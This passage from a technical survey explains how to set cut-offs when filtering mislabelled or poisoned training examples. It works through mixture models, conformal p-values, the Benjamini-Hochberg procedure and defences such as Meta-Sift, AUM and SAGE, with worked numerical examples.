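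In the worked example, where clean scores centre on 0 and bad scores on 3, an example with a score of 2.5 has a 69% chance of being bad if the contamination rate is 10%. It therefore counts as 0.69 of a bad example and 0.31 of a clean one. Each round of this procedure either makes the observed scores more probable under the model or leaves their probability unchanged, and the program stops when the improvement becomes negligible. It may stop at a solution that is not the best one, so users commonly try several starting guesses.

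The probabilities from the last round (called posterior probabilities) give the cut-off. The usual choice is the score at which an example is equally likely to be clean or bad. If the groups have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, this is

t = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + σ²/(μ₂ − μ₁) × ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

Removing examples whose probability of being bad is above 50% matches the cost-based cut-off when keeping a bad example and removing a good one are equally harmful. If keeping a bad example is ten times as harmful, the same fit can be used with a cut-off of about 9%. Adding up the probabilities for the examples that are kept estimates the number of bad ones among them.

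If the good and bad scores have different spreads, the formula changes and there can be two cut-offs. Suppose the bad scores in the worked example had a standard deviation of 2. At a 10% contamination rate, the model would also label scores below about −4.4 as bad, because the wider curve is higher at both extremes. Examples with such low scores are the least suspicious, so a filter should use only the upper cut-off.

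### Why training loss separates the groups

Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss early in training because a neural network first learns patterns that many examples share. Random wrong labels push the network's weights in many different directions, so they have little effect until later.

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, turn this into a calculation. They give each training example a trust value between 0 and 1, and train the network towards a blend of the given label and its own prediction. The higher the trust, the more the label counts. The slope of the loss with respect to the trust value is

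−ln p(label) − H,

where p(label) is the probability that the network gives to the label, and H is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how unsure it is. Training raises the trust when this slope is negative and lowers it when it is positive. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the network gives "cat" a probability of 70% and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. The entropy is then 1.27. The first term is 0.36 if the label is "cat" and 3.40 if it is "dog", so trust rises for the correct label and falls for the wrong one.

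The gap doesn't last, because a network that trains for long enough memorises the wrong labels too. When Moturu and colleagues mislabelled half of a set of skin images, the accuracy of ordinary training peaked at 75% and then fell to 56%. The mixture therefore has to be fitted after the network has learned the common patterns but before it has memorised many mistakes. Moturu and colleagues fit theirs after five passes through the data.

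The method can fail when labelling mistakes are systematic. If annotators consistently give one kind of image the same wrong label, the network learns the mistake as a pattern, and those examples have a low loss, like many backdoor examples. A two-group fit may then put them in the "clean" group and flag difficult but correctly labelled examples.

### The methods of 2019 and 2020

Most current methods build on two earlier ones. In one of these, from 2019, Eric Arazo and colleagues fitted two Beta distributions to the training losses. A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, so the losses must be rescaled. It can also be lopsided, which suits clean losses because they pile up near zero. They used each example's probability of being clean to adjust how much its label counted, and deleted no examples.

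DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi published in 2020, fits two Gaussians. It keeps the label of any example whose probability of being clean exceeds a threshold. It discards the other labels but still trains on their images as unlabelled data. It trains two networks at the same time, and each selects examples for the other.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XMix*, measured how well DivideMix separates clean from bad examples. They replaced a share of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and counted what it kept:

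| Noise level | Share of clean examples that lost their label | Bad share of the labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 14.7% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 90% | 23.0% | 61.4% |
| 98% | 68.6% | 82.7% |

At a noise level of 20%, the labels the method kept were almost all correct, but it had discarded the labels of more than 6,000 clean images. Final accuracy was still 96.1%. A clean image is useful for training even without its label, so false removals do less harm here than in a filter that deletes whole examples. At 90% noise, most of the labels it kept were wrong, and accuracy fell to 76.0%.

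According to Li, Lu and colleagues, setting DivideMix's threshold also requires prior knowledge of the noise level or manual tuning. So fitting a mixture didn't fully remove the need to assume a noise level.

### Cutting where the two curves cross

*Detect and Correct* (Grinberg, Harel and colleagues, 2025) describes D&C-Net, which needs no such choice. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step) to exaggerate the difference between clean and mislabelled examples. It then fits two Gaussians to the losses by expectation-maximisation. The cut-off is the loss that maximises the average of the share of the clean group below it and the share of the mislabelled group above it.

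This maximum lies where p(s) = q(s), which is where the two curves cross before they are scaled by the size of each group. The fitted contamination rate therefore has no effect on the cut-off. In the worked example, the curves cross at 1.5 whatever the rate is. For 100,000 examples, the expected removals compare with those at the equal-probability cut-off as follows:

| Contamination rate | Equal-probability cut-off | Bad removed | Clean removed | Bad removed, cut at 1.5 | Clean removed, cut at 1.5 |
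|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 21 of 100 | 7 | 93 | 6,670 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 490 of 1,000 | 120 | 930 | 6,610 |
| 10% | 2.23 | 7,790 of 10,000 | 1,150 | 9,330 | 6,010 |

The probability that an example at the crossing point is bad equals the contamination rate. At 1% contamination, the rule flags anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad, which makes sense only if keeping a bad example does 99 times as much harm as losing a clean one. Grinberg and colleagues describe their criterion as minimising the probability of misclassification, but this is true only when the two groups are the same size. At 1% contamination, the crossing point misclassifies about 6,700 examples, while the equal-probability cut-off misclassifies about 630.

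False alarms harm D&C-Net less than they would harm a deletion filter, because it adjusts the loss of flagged examples and still trains on them. With half of CIFAR-10's labels replaced at random, it reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100, it scored 2.6 points below the same competing method when 20% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular wrong class. The tests covered noise rates of 20% and 50%, where the crossing point is a reasonable cut-off. Grinberg and colleagues report the trained models' accuracy, but not how close the fitted noise rates came to the true ones.

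### Separate mixtures for different kinds of example

Some classes are harder to learn than others, so with a single mixture, examples from a hard class may be assigned to the bad group. Li, Luo and Aickelin (2025), in *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records*, fit a separate pair of Beta distributions to the losses of each class. They trust an example's label if its loss is below the clean group's mean and ignore the label if the loss is above the bad group's mean. For losses in between, they blend the label with the model's prediction.

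Cutting at the two means is cautious. In the worked example at 10% contamination, it would keep the labels of about 45,000 clean examples and 13 bad ones, and ignore the labels of about 5,000 bad examples and 120 clean ones. The other half of the dataset would have scores between the two means.

For some tasks, the kind of labelling mistake matters more than the class. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained small models to find names of people, places and other entities in text labelled by a large language model. They took the words where a small model disagreed with the label, fitted two Beta distributions to the small model's confidence, and ignored the words on the side of the equal-probability cut-off where the label was more likely to be wrong.

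Compared with no filtering, using one mixture for all disagreements lowered the F1 score on two of the four datasets, from 69.6 to 64.4 and from 58.7 to 56.9, and barely changed it on the other two. Most words are not part of a name, and a shared cut-off did not account for this imbalance. Fitting a mixture only to words labelled as non-names, to catch names the language model had missed, raised the two scores that had fallen to 70.7 and 59.5.

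Filtering both kinds of disagreement with separate cut-offs removed too much and was again worse than no filtering on those two datasets. The best variant was usually the one that targeted the most common kind of mistake, but identifying that kind requires some verified labels. For people without such labels, Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest looking for missed names by default.

### Three groups

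With only two groups, every borderline example has to be classed as either clean or bad. In preliminary experiments with LiNC, Moturu and colleagues found that using two groups changed many correct labels, though they give no figures. They instead fit three Gaussians to the trust values and interpret them as bad, ambiguous and clean. LiNC replaces labels only in the bad group, which has the lowest trust.

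On abdominal scans with 20% wrong labels, the trust values ranked examples with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.913 for the best of seven other scores. Across ten medical image datasets with half of the labels wrong, average accuracy at the end of training rose from 59% to 80%. The ranking and the correction both contribute to that gain, so we can't tell from it how much the third group helped.

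### Estimating the rate from the labels

Li, Lu and colleagues instead estimate the contamination rate from how often similar images share a label. Their method, XMix, uses a network trained without labels to find the ten images most visually similar to each training image. These should belong to the same class, so disagreement between their labels suggests mistakes. XMix converts the rate of agreement into a noise rate, using a curve fitted to versions of CIFAR-10 with known noise.

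The result is meant only to place a dataset in a coarse band, such as low, moderate, high or extreme. The band then determines the threshold and other settings for the mixture model. A short calculation shows why a finer estimate would be difficult. If a share w of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over nine other classes, two images of the same class have matching labels with probability

(1 − w)² + w²/9.

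This falls from 81% to 64% as w rises from 10% to 20%, but only from 14% to 11% as w rises from 70% to 80%. A few neighbours from the wrong class could easily hide the smaller drop. Li, Lu and colleagues found that the coarse band was enough in practice, because the methods they tested depended much more on the band than on the exact rate within it.

XMix fits a mixture to the losses of each class, then restores the labels of images that resemble a selected image and share its label. At 80% noise, this reduced the share of clean images that lost their label from 47% to 4%, but raised the share of kept labels that were wrong from 20% to 34%. At 90% noise, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 91.2%. Most of the improvement came from the new selection step, so the improvement is weak evidence for the rate estimate.

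Other work replaces the single rate with a label-noise transition matrix, which gives the probability that an example of one class carries the label of another. Together with the class proportions, this matrix determines the contamination rate. Until recently, estimates of the matrix had no guarantees for a finite amount of data. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee.

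To estimate the probabilities for cats, for example, their method trains a classifier to recognise images labelled "cat" and accepts only images that it is very sure about. Nearly all of these should really be cats, so the share of them labelled "dog" estimates how often cats carry that label. With a chosen set of m accepted images and K classes, every estimate for cats is, with 95% probability, within

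C(R + e) + √(2 ln(20K)/m)

of the truth. R is the smallest possible share of non-cats among that many accepted images, and e measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible selection. C gets larger as wrong labels become more common.

The last term, sampling error, is about 10 percentage points for 1,000 accepted images and 3 points for 10,000 when there are ten classes. The first term doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. If 20% of labels are wrong and spread evenly, C is about 2.6, so a 1% share of non-cats under the best selection can add 2.6 points. The user can't calculate this term because it depends on the true labels, so the guarantee doesn't provide an error bar.

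The guarantee is looser for a version that uses the data to choose a cut-off on the classifier's score. If half of 50,000 examples are set aside for that choice, the sampling term stays above 1 until the method accepts almost 19,000 images. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative below that number. The method did much better in tests than the guarantee implies, and its error kept falling as the data grew, while an older estimator's error levelled off. All the results assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so they don't cover attacks that target particular images or annotators who struggle with particular ones.

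### A distribution for the contamination rate

The methods above produce a single rate, or a band. Perini and colleagues estimate a whole probability distribution for it, with a method called γGMM that needs neither labels nor a trained classifier. It works as follows:

1. Ten standard outlier detectors score every example. One measures the distance to the nearest neighbours, for instance, and another how easily random splits of the data isolate the example. After a logarithm and rescaling, the ten scores become the coordinates of a point.
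2. A Gaussian mixture with a Dirichlet-process prior divides the points into groups. This prior lets the data determine the number of groups, and favours a few large groups while allowing very small ones. The method assumes that each group is entirely clean or entirely bad.
3. The method ranks the groups by how suspicious they are. For each detector, it divides the group's mean score by one plus its standard deviation, then averages the results. A tight group of high scores ranks above a loose one.
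4. A group can be bad only if every group ranked above it is bad. An S-shaped function of the group's suspiciousness gives the probability that it is bad in that case.
5. The contamination rate is the combined size of the bad groups. Its distribution reflects uncertainty about both the number of bad groups and their sizes.

γGMM calculates the S-shaped function's two unknown settings from the user's estimates of the probability that the data contain no bad examples and the probability that more than 15% are bad. Both probabilities default to 1%.

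For example, suppose the three most suspicious groups contain 2%, 3% and 11% of the data, in that order, and the next group is too large to count as bad. The first answer gives the most suspicious group a 99% chance of being bad. Suppose the second group has a 60% chance of being bad if the first is. All three groups make up 16% of the data, and the second answer gives a 1% chance that they are all bad. This leaves a 40% chance that the contamination rate is 2% and a 58% chance that it is 5%. The average, 3.9%, is the best single estimate, although neither likely case has that rate.

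Perini and colleagues tested γGMM on 22 datasets with known contamination rates, two of them from wind turbines with icing blades. They compared it with 21 rules that set a cut-off directly, including the interquartile rule, and averaged each rule's results over the ten detectors. γGMM's estimate of the contamination rate had a mean error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the next best rule, which is based on a statistical test for outliers, and 3.6 for the third. Its lead over the runner-up was modest, with an average rank of 2.13 compared with 2.30.

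The distributions were also well calibrated. A range that should contain the true contamination rate half the time did so in roughly half of the datasets, and ranges with other probabilities were similarly accurate. The expected and observed frequencies differed by less than 5 percentage points in more than 76% of cases and never by more than 10. With 22 datasets, each dataset changes the observed frequency by 4.5 points, so the test could not have detected small errors. On two datasets, the distribution gave the true rate little probability.

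Setting the cut-off from the estimated rate instead of the true one lowered the F1 score by about 12% on average. The loss was 13% for the next best rule and 28% for the one after that. These figures cover only the detectors that ranked best on each dataset. The standard deviation was 23%, so the loss on some datasets was much larger than average. In a quarter of cases, the estimated rate gave a better F1 score than the true one because the ranking of examples was imperfect.

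An average error of 2.6 points is good for a dataset with 10% bad examples, but much less useful when 0.1% are bad. The method also assumes that the rate is below 25%, since it leaves out any group that would bring the total to that level. Varying the answers to the two questions from 0.01% to 10% had little effect on calibration. The method still worked fairly well with five detectors instead of ten.

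### When the fitted groups are not the clean and bad examples

When bad examples are rare, both of the fitted groups may be clean. ASSET avoids this problem by fitting only one Gaussian. Suppose the worked example contains 100 bad examples centred on 3 and 5,000 unusual clean examples centred on 2. Using the second Gaussian for the unusual clean group improves the log-likelihood by about 640. In a dataset without that group, using it for the 100 bad examples improves the log-likelihood by only about 31. The second Gaussian therefore fits the unusual clean group, and the estimated contamination rate is about 5% instead of 0.1%. The equal-probability cut-off would then remove about 2,200 clean examples to catch 70 bad ones.

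Adding groups could solve this, but someone has to decide how many. A common method is to choose the number that minimises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

(k/2) ln n − ln L,

where k is the number of unknowns in the model, n the number of examples and L the likelihood. The first term penalises complicated models. For one-dimensional scores, each extra Gaussian adds three unknowns, which costs about 17 for 100,000 examples. In the original worked example, a second group is worth adding when 100 examples are bad. With 50 bad examples, the improvement is only about 11, so the BIC usually selects a single group and the estimated contamination rate is zero.

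Overlap between good and bad scores can also hide the second group, even when contamination is much higher. If the bad scores centred on 1 instead of 3, a dataset of 10,000 examples with 10% contamination would look almost exactly like one slightly wider Gaussian. Adding a second group would improve the log-likelihood by about 4, but the penalty is about 14, so selecting by BIC would leave the 1,000 bad examples undetected.

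Assuming the wrong shape for the distributions causes the opposite error. If clean losses follow an exponential distribution, two Gaussians fit them better than one even when every example is clean, and the second Gaussian describes the upper tail of the clean losses. More data doesn't help, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for the extra Gaussian grows only with log n. Beta distributions can fit a skewed group more closely, but Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of two may still be the wrong model.

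A method with a fixed number of groups treats some examples as bad even when all the data are clean. Moturu and colleagues point out that LiNC always finds three groups and therefore always has a "bad" group to correct. They suspect that this caused their worst result, on tissue images with 10% wrong labels, where accuracy at the end of training was 95.4% without LiNC and 91.5% with it. This was the only decline in 50 combinations of dataset and noise rate.

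Li, Miller and colleagues, in *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, use the BIC both to choose the number of groups and to decide which examples to remove. They fit a mixture to the features of each class, such as word counts or a network's internal representations. For each group, they test whether the BIC improves when examples move to whichever group in any class explains them best. They make the change that improves it most, repeat until no change helps, and remove the examples that ended up in a class other than their label. The method needs no assumed contamination rate or trusted set, and it can finish without removing any examples.

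On clean data, the method removed nothing from one image dataset, 2.7% of a five-class version of CIFAR-10 and 4.7% of a set of handwritten digits. Some of these false removals may have been harmless. In a test on clean emails, the emails it removed fitted the spam and non-spam groups about equally well, and a classifier trained without them was slightly more accurate.

With 800 mislabelled images among 20,000 clean ones from CIFAR-10, the method caught about 740 and also removed almost 1,000 clean images. With 4,000 mislabelled images, recall stayed at 93%, but the false-removal rate rose from 5% to 16%. The representations came from a network trained on the poisoned data, so more mislabelled images also made the classes harder to tell apart. When Li, Miller and colleagues used a network trained without labels instead, the false-removal rate stayed between 7% and 9% across the attacks.

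## Cut-offs calibrated on examples of known status

A mixture model has to assume a shape for the distribution of clean scores, but a trusted set (a small set of examples whose status is known) can be used to estimate it directly. The simplest method scores the trusted clean examples and puts the cut-off at the 95th percentile of their scores. About 5% of the clean training examples then score above the cut-off, whatever the contamination rate or the shape of the distribution.

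This fixes the false-removal rate but promises nothing about recall. In the worked example, where clean scores centre on 0 and bad scores on 3, the cut-off is 1.64 and catches 91% of the bad examples. If the bad scores centred on 1, the same cut-off would catch only 26%, and the trusted set would give no warning of this. (Some backdoor filters calibrated to a 5% false-removal rate have indeed failed.)

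Even the 5% false-removal rate is only an average over the trusted sets the user might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result that gives the exact distribution of this rate for a trusted set of a given size. For a target of 5%, the actual rate is between 1.6% and 9.9% in 95% of cases with 100 trusted examples, and between 3.7% and 6.4% with 1,000. The relative error is roughly 1/√(nα) for n trusted examples and a target of α, so stricter targets need larger trusted sets. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, the typical error is about a third of the target.

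### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value shows where an example's score would rank among the trusted scores:

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high)/(n + 1).

If 24 of 1,000 trusted examples score at least as high as a training example, its p-value is (24 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 2.5%. Removing every example with a p-value of 5% or less is almost the same as cutting at the 95th percentile. The added 1s make the guarantee hold exactly even when the trusted set is small.

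The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. A clean training example is one of n + 1 clean examples, and if nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that it ranks in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. This assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping a trusted example with a clean training example does not change any probabilities. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions for when the inputs in the two groups have different distributions.

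Exchangeability is easy to violate when filtering training data. If people choose clear, typical examples for the trusted set, unusual but legitimate training examples will score above the cut-off too often. Scoring examples with a model trained on the data being filtered can also violate exchangeability, because the model usually has a lower loss on its own training examples than on trusted examples it has never seen. A cut-off based on trusted losses will then be too high. One way to avoid this is to train on half of the data, score the other half, and then swap.

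### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Cutting at a fixed p-value doesn't adapt to the contamination rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does, because it tries to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of removed examples that are clean. For m training examples and a target of α, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m.
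3. Remove the r examples with the smallest p-values.

If the filter removes every example with a p-value of at most u, it removes at most about um clean ones, where m is the number of examples tested. Dividing um by the number of removals, r, gives an estimate of the share of removed examples that are clean. The procedure chooses the largest u for which this estimate is no more than α. When many bad examples have small p-values, r is larger, so the filter can remove more clean examples while keeping the estimate within α.

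For 100,000 training examples and an unlimited trusted set, a target of 10% compares with the 95th percentile as follows:

| Contamination rate | Bad removed, 95th percentile | Clean removed, 95th percentile | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Bad removed | Clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 of 100 | 5,000 | 4.22 | 11 | 1 |
| 1% | 910 of 1,000 | 4,950 | 3.35 | 360 | 40 |
| 10% | 9,120 of 10,000 | 4,500 | 2.41 | 7,220 | 710 |

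Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most α times the clean share of the data. They assume that the scores have no ties and that the clean training examples are independent of each other and of the trusted set. The bad examples can have any distribution.

The proof isn't trivial because all the p-values depend on the same trusted set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value will be too small. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence, but some other methods do not, including Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to test whether a dataset contains any outliers. With large samples and three times as many test examples as trusted ones, Fisher's test raises a false alarm on about 20% of clean datasets instead of the intended 5%.

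A refinement called Storey's correction also estimates the clean share. The p-values of clean examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them exceed 0.5. Doubling the share of all p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the clean share, and subtracting the result from 1 estimates the contamination rate. Bad examples that score like clean ones also have large p-values, so this estimate of the contamination rate tends to be too low, like Patra and Sen's. Bates and colleagues show that the correction preserves the guarantee. The correction makes little difference when contamination is rare, since a clean share of 90% raises the target only from 10% to about 11%.

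The guarantee doesn't cover how many bad examples the procedure finds, since a filter that removes nothing has a false discovery rate of zero. In tests on seven standard datasets, with 10% outliers and a target false discovery rate of 20%, the average rate was between 2.5% and 20.2%. Average recall was 98% on space shuttle data, 68% on credit card fraud, 18% on mammography and zero on one image dataset. The procedure was the same each time, so the differences come mainly from how well the scores ranked the examples.

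The target false discovery rate sets the trade-off between keeping bad examples and losing clean ones. In the worked example, if keeping a bad example does ten times as much harm as losing a clean one, the best cut-off gives a false discovery rate of 41% at a contamination rate of 10%, 60% at 1% and 71% at 0.1%. The conventional targets of 5% or 10% make sense when each discovery leads to an expensive investigation, but they may be far too strict for cleaning training data.

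### How large the trusted set has to be

No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is a serious limit when the training set is much larger than the trusted set. Take 1,000 trusted examples, 100,000 training examples and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure accepts it only if

1/1,001 ≤ r × 0.1/100,000,

so r must be at least 1,000. At least 1,000 training examples have to score above every trusted example before the procedure will remove them. Otherwise, about 2,000 have to score above all but one of the trusted examples, or about 3,000 above all but two, and so on. If none of these conditions holds, the procedure removes nothing.

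In the worked example at 1% contamination, the highest of 1,000 trusted scores is typically about 3.2. Only about 490 training examples score higher, so the procedure would usually leave all 1,000 bad examples in the data. It needs at least 2,500 trusted examples to reach the table's cut-off of 3.35. At 0.1% contamination, it needs more than 80,000, nearly as many as there are training examples.

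A higher target reduces this requirement. With a target of 60%, only about 170 examples need to score above the whole trusted set. The same 1,000 trusted examples would then support a cut-off of about 2.28, which removes 760 bad examples and 1,120 clean ones. This is almost the best possible result if keeping a bad example does ten times as much harm as removing a clean one.

Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values upwards so that they are valid for at least 90% of individual trusted sets, and not only on average. This stronger guarantee can make outliers harder to detect. With 1,000 trusted examples, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. At a target of 10%, 4,600 training examples would then have to score above every trusted example. A similar adjustment reduced average recall from 42% to 10% on a dataset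 of handwritten digits, but made almost no difference on the shuttle data.

### Bad examples in the trusted set

Verifying thousands of examples takes a lot of work, and a few bad ones may remain in the trusted set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes a conformal filter remove too few examples. Bad examples in the trusted set tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of the examples being tested and so mask outliers among them. The false-removal rate then falls below its target, and recall falls too.

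Suppose 5% of a large trusted set in the worked example is bad. With a target false-removal rate of 5%, the cut-off (the 95th percentile of the trusted scores) rises from 1.64 to 2.26, and recall drops from 91% to 77%. With a target of 1%, the cut-off rises from 2.33 to 3.85, and recall drops from 75% to 20%. Contamination lowers recall most when it exceeds the target false-removal rate, because most of the trusted scores near the cut-off then belong to bad examples.

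The filter is conservative only if the bad examples in the trusted set tend to score high. For a target false-removal rate of α, Bashari and colleagues require that, on average, less than a share 1 − α of these bad examples score at or below the cut-off. If bad examples score lower than clean ones, as an attacker might arrange, the false-removal rate can exceed α.

An obvious remedy is to discard the highest-scoring trusted examples before calibrating. But some of these are clean, and without them the clean scores look lower than they are. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six collections of images with a target false-removal rate of 1%, and discarded exactly the right number of examples each time. They also tried having an annotator check the 50 highest-scoring trusted examples and removing only those that were actually bad. The average false-removal rates were:

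| Bad share of the trusted set | No cleaning | Highest scores discarded | 50 highest scores checked | Only clean examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Discarding examples by score breaks the guarantee even when the assumed contamination rate is correct. Checking 50 examples preserved the guarantee and, at 5% contamination, raised recall by 79% relative to no cleaning, compared with 96% for a perfectly clean set. Using the same 50 checks to build a small clean set from random examples was useless at this target, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 examples is about 2%.

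### Defences that learn from a trusted set

A percentile treats a bad trusted example as one score among many. Other defences train on the trusted set or use it to repair a model, and they can be much more fragile. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, put bad examples into the trusted sets of five such defences:

| Defence | What the result measures | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Bad examples in the trusted set |
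|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | AUROC for recognising backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Accuracy with 20% wrong labels | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 |

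Without a defence, the attack success rate was 97.4% and the accuracy with wrong labels was 70.0%. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU paste a reconstructed trigger onto trusted images and train the model to ignore it, but any poisoned images among the trusted ones train the model to respond to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive because it pastes the trigger onto fewer images.

Zeng and colleagues write in their summary that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% of bad examples, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, and MW-Net still did better than no defence at 20%. The frequency detector's collapse may also be an extreme case. In another experiment, they chose the detector's 100 trusted images at random from data with 5% poison, and it still caught 45% of the poisoned images, compared with 89% when the trusted set was clean.

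Human checking doesn't reliably prevent contamination. Zeng and colleagues had 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies look for poison in sets of 1,000 small photographs, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, 11% when it changed both the image and the label, and more than 86% when it changed only the image. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. After an image-only attack, the images that passed inspection would still be about 9.5% poisoned, down from 10%.

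### Sifting a trusted set out of untrusted data

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset of the contaminated data. A model trained only on clean examples should have a high loss on poisoned ones, because the poison follows different patterns. Meta-Sift therefore searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Trying every split is infeasible, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class. It assumes that most examples in every class are clean.

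Against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. Five simpler rankings often did worse than random selection. With the images Meta-Sift selected, the defence I-BAU reduced the success rate of a simple patch attack to 10.7%, slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images. The method is reliable for only about 5% of the data, which is enough for most defences that need a trusted set but not for training a model.

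Examples selected this way are unsuitable for setting a percentile or calculating conformal p-values because they look more consistent with the rest of the data than ordinary clean examples do. In the extreme case where the filter and the sifting step rank examples identically, a trusted set taken from the least suspicious 5% would cause the filter to remove almost all the clean data.

Meta-Sift's ranking is also poor at finding bad examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used it to remove the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from CIFAR-10 training sets with 500 poisoned images. Even in the best setting, this removed only 105 of the poisoned images on average. A ranking can be very accurate at the clean end and still mix clean and bad examples at the other end.

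### Deliberate mistakes as a yardstick

Known bad examples make it possible to choose the filter's recall, just as clean ones do for the false-removal rate. If the cut-off lies below 99% of their scores, the filter will catch about 99% of other bad examples whose scores are distributed similarly. Mislabelled examples are easy to produce by assigning wrong labels on purpose.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a filter that needs no trusted set. It scores each example using the network's logits, the raw values the network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the highest logit of any other class. A bird mislabelled as a dog tends to have a low margin for the same reason that it has a high loss early in training. The area under the margin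 is the average margin over the training period, and a low value suggests that the label is wrong.

To set the cut-off, they assign some of the training examples to an invented class:

1. For N examples in c classes, choose N/(c + 1) at random and give them the label of a new class that doesn't exist.
2. Train the network on all the data until the learning rate would normally first drop, before it has memorised many wrong labels.
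3. Find the 99th percentile of the average margins in the invented class.
4. Remove every other example whose average margin is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different random selection, to judge the examples that were in the invented class the first time.

With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 4,090 go into the invented class. Their new labels are all certainly wrong, whereas a random label from the existing classes might accidentally correct a mislabelled image. The two partial training runs take about as much compute as training one network normally.

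The removal fraction varied widely between datasets, as an adaptive cut-off should:

| Dataset | Share removed | Test error without filtering | Test error with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Clothing photographs from the web (100,000) | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| Web images in 50 classes | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
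| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |

For CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues tried many other removal fractions, and test error was lowest close to the cut-off their method chose. This is good evidence for the method, although the removal fraction isn't an estimate of the contamination rate. On the full set of a million clothing photographs, the filter removed 10.7%, compared with 16.7% of the smaller sample. The share of wrong labels should be about the same in both, so the difference probably comes from how the network learns from more data.

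In CIFAR-10 with randomly replaced labels, the filter reduced the error from 25.0% to 9.8% when 20% of the labels were wrong. This was close to the 9.0% error of a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the gap was much larger, with an error of 45.6% for the filter and 12.6% for the network trained only on correctly labelled images.

The method assumes that real labelling mistakes are as hard to learn as the invented class. If 40% of all birds are labelled "dog" and the rest are labelled correctly, the network learns to give birds a probability of about 40% for "dog" but only about 9% for the invented class. The mislabelled birds then have higher margins than the deliberate mistakes, so the filter keeps them. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were changed in this systematic way, the filter reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, though it still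 worked well at 20%. The filter would probably miss backdoor examples too, since a network learns their triggers quickly.

Some later work uses the score without this cut-off. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), for example, uses average margin to find wrong labels in tabular data but leaves out the invented class.

### A few verified poisoned examples

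Backdoor examples are harder to imitate, because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Han and colleagues therefore use real ones. Their method, SAGE, needs only 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different set of photographs converts every image into a list of 256 numbers, and SAGE measures the similarity between each training image and each verified image on a scale from −1 to 1. An image's suspicion score is

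(sum of e^(τ × similarity) over the poisoned images)/(the same sum over all verified images),

where τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

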